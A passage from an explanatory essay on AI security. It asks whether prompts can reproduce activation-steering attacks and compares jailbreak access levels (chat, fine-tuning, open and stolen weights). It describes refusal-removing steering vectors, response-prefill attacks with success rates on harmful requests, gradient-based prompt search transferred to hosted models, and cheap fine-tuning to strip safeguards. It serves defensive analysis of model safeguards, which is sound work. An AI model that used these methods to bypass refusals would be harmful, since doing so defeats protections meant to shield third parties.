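g(θ) = ‖h′ − h̃‖²

which is zero only when the two states match exactly. As a tiny example, suppose that a model has a single weight w. One prompt gives the state w, steering adds 2w, and another prompt gives the state w². The steered state matches the other prompt's only if 3w = w², so w has to be 0 or 3. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly either.

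The same reasoning works with billions of weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. For any pair of prompts, Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights that makes the two states differ, which rules out the first possibility. The step from random weights to trained ones comes from earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely give different states. Because prompts can be listed one after another, the zero probabilities for all of them still add up to zero.

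An attacker could design a vector that makes the model's state match another prompt's state at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two states would then almost surely differ at the next token.

They also looked for matching prompts in three small models, with half a billion to a billion weights. They tested two steering vectors, one that removed refusals and one that gave the model an "evil" personality, with ten prompts each. Their main search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activations, then moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced the unsteered reply.

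This search considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers in front of a harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B complied more often, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples. When the researchers told the same model to copy out a steered reply, it did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

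### Near misses and equal behaviour

A counting argument makes the theorem less surprising. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, prompts of ten tokens. That number is huge but finite, while a vector of real numbers can vary continuously, so a randomly chosen vector has probability zero of matching any point in a given finite set.

A point that no prompt reaches exactly may still be very close to one that a prompt does reach. If 10⁴⁷ points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random number will match none of them, but the nearest will be only about 10⁻⁴⁷ away. In the residual stream, the points may be much further apart because there are so many dimensions. Splitting each of 2,048 dimensions in half gives more than 10⁶¹⁶ cells, so the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts can occupy almost none of them. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, so counting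 alone can't settle whether some prompt comes close. Mishra and colleagues leave this question and the effect of rounding to future work, though they found the same pattern in a model whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits.

An attacker doesn't need to match the state that steering produces, since many states lead to the same reply. In the two-dimensional example of steering, projecting out the refusal direction produced the state (3.2, −2.4), and the model answered. If a jailbreak instead produces (4, −2), the refusal scores 2.4 and the correct answer 4.4, so the model still answers with a probability of about 88%.

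In a similar test, Mishra and colleagues forced several models to begin their replies with "Here" and compared this with steering. The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that got a reply without a standard refusal phrase.

| Model | No attack | Reply begins with "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 93 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 48 | 77 | 100 |
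| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91 |

These figures probably overstate the harm, because a reply can avoid the standard phrases and still be useless. Ordinary chat windows don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer, though some developer interfaces have allowed it. Even so, one word had nearly as much effect as steering in both ordinary Llama models, although no prompt can reproduce their steered states.

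The paper's claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" is therefore too strong if "behavior" means what the user sees. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a jailbreak may work just as well through a different internal process.

The last row of the table supports their more cautious point, that a successful steering attack doesn't prove that a prompt attack exists. The model in that row had latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep refusing while something disturbs its activations. It fully resisted the "Here" attack but not steering. Che and colleagues found a similar gap with circuit breakers, where tampering recovered far more than prompts did. In both cases, a better prompt attack might narrow the gap.

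*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) takes the opposite approach and builds steering that imitates a prompt. It found that common steering methods don't work the way prompts do, because a prompt's influence varies from token to token. Adjusting the steering strength at each token brought steering closer to prompting, though prompts remained better for complex instructions. But imitating a prompt by steering is easier than the reverse, and doesn't show that a prompt can imitate an arbitrary steering vector.

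### What each kind of access permits

An attacker who can tamper with a model may reach far more capabilities than one who can only prompt it, so anyone who claims that a capability is unreachable has to specify what access the attacker has.

| Access | Prompts | Further training | Editing activations and weights | Outside filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | yes | no | no | stay on |
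| Fine-tuning service | yes | yes, on data the provider can inspect | no | stay on |
| Open weights | yes | yes | yes | attacker can omit them |
| Stolen weights | yes | yes | yes | attacker can omit them |

With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains and runs a private copy of the model. This allows relearning attacks but not steering. The provider can refuse suspicious training data, but this protection is limited because training on harmless Wikipedia articles has weakened some forms of unlearning.

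An attacker with the weights can do everything else in the table without anyone watching. Open weights also help in attacking hosted models. Bhargava and colleagues' search uses the model's gradients to find longer prompts, and a chat interface doesn't reveal those gradients. An attacker can run the search on an open-weight model and try the resulting prompts on a hosted one, though the hosted model may not respond in the same way.

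Stolen weights permit the same attacks as open weights, but they may contain more capabilities. A developer can delete a virology module before publishing a model, but a thief may get the full version reserved for verified customers. Isolating capabilities in removable modules therefore protects a published model much better than a stolen one. Fewer people are likely to have a stolen model at first, but the developer may not know about the theft.

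### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

Companies now commonly build commercial products on open-weight models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies that use Chinese ones and released their findings on 20 November in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) explains that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American models.

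*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

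Guests can reach Airbnb's assistant only through chat, but anyone can download the Qwen model it is built on, look for prompts that get past the model's refusals, and try them on the assistant. Airbnb's customisation might block some of those prompts. If one works, the damage depends mostly on what Airbnb has connected to the assistant, since an attacker who wants Qwen's other capabilities can get them from the downloaded model.

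The more serious risk is to third parties. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits by itself. The developer rated it as comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee writes that anyone can strip Zhipu's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing, which is plausible because fine-tuning attacks on smaller models have been cheap. At that cost, trained refusals on an open-weight model are not a real barrier to an attacker seeking a capability this dangerous.

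The developer also can't recall the model. The committee points out that a company can download it once, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside other products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend an AI bill of materials, which would help a company find out which models it is running. Zhou and colleagues' experience with ordinary software suggests the limits of such a list, because 104 of the 113 alarms produced from an accurate list of components were false. Engineers could use call graphs to discard many of those false alarms, but the owner of a model has no equivalent way to do so.

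The committees are mainly worried about dependence on China, and they also recommend developing American open-weight models. These would reduce that dependence, but an attacker who downloaded one would have the same access to its internals as with a Chinese open-weight model.

### Proving that a capability is unreachable

Neither Bhargava and colleagues' bound nor Mishra and colleagues' theorem establishes that a capability is unreachable if it remains in the weights of a working model. The bound covers only a single layer. The theorem covers whole models, but it concerns exact internal states, while an attacker cares about the reply.

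An engineer can also state more precisely what needs to be proved. The flawed function in Brotli is a particular piece of code, so a tool can try to prove that it never runs. To prove that no prompt can extract help with making a pathogen, a developer would first have to define which replies count as help. The proof would then have to cover every prompt that fits in the model's input, including conversations in which each message looks innocent.

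The narrower guarantees from isolation and Nested Least-Privilege Networks don't close this gap. A virology module that the operator leaves out of the computation is as unreachable as dead code, but the rest of the model may have learned some virology, which an attacker might still reach.

With open weights, an attacker can set the model's internal state directly, so any capability the weights still contain has to count as reachable.

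The developer of a hosted model can make the more modest claim that testers with a certain kind of access, budget and set of attacks failed to reach the capability. This is similar to the evidence that Barsch and colleagues collect for a "not affected" verdict. Such a claim can justify releasing a model, but a new jailbreak can suddenly overturn it. It also stops applying when the developer retrains the model or changes its filters, as the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra showed.
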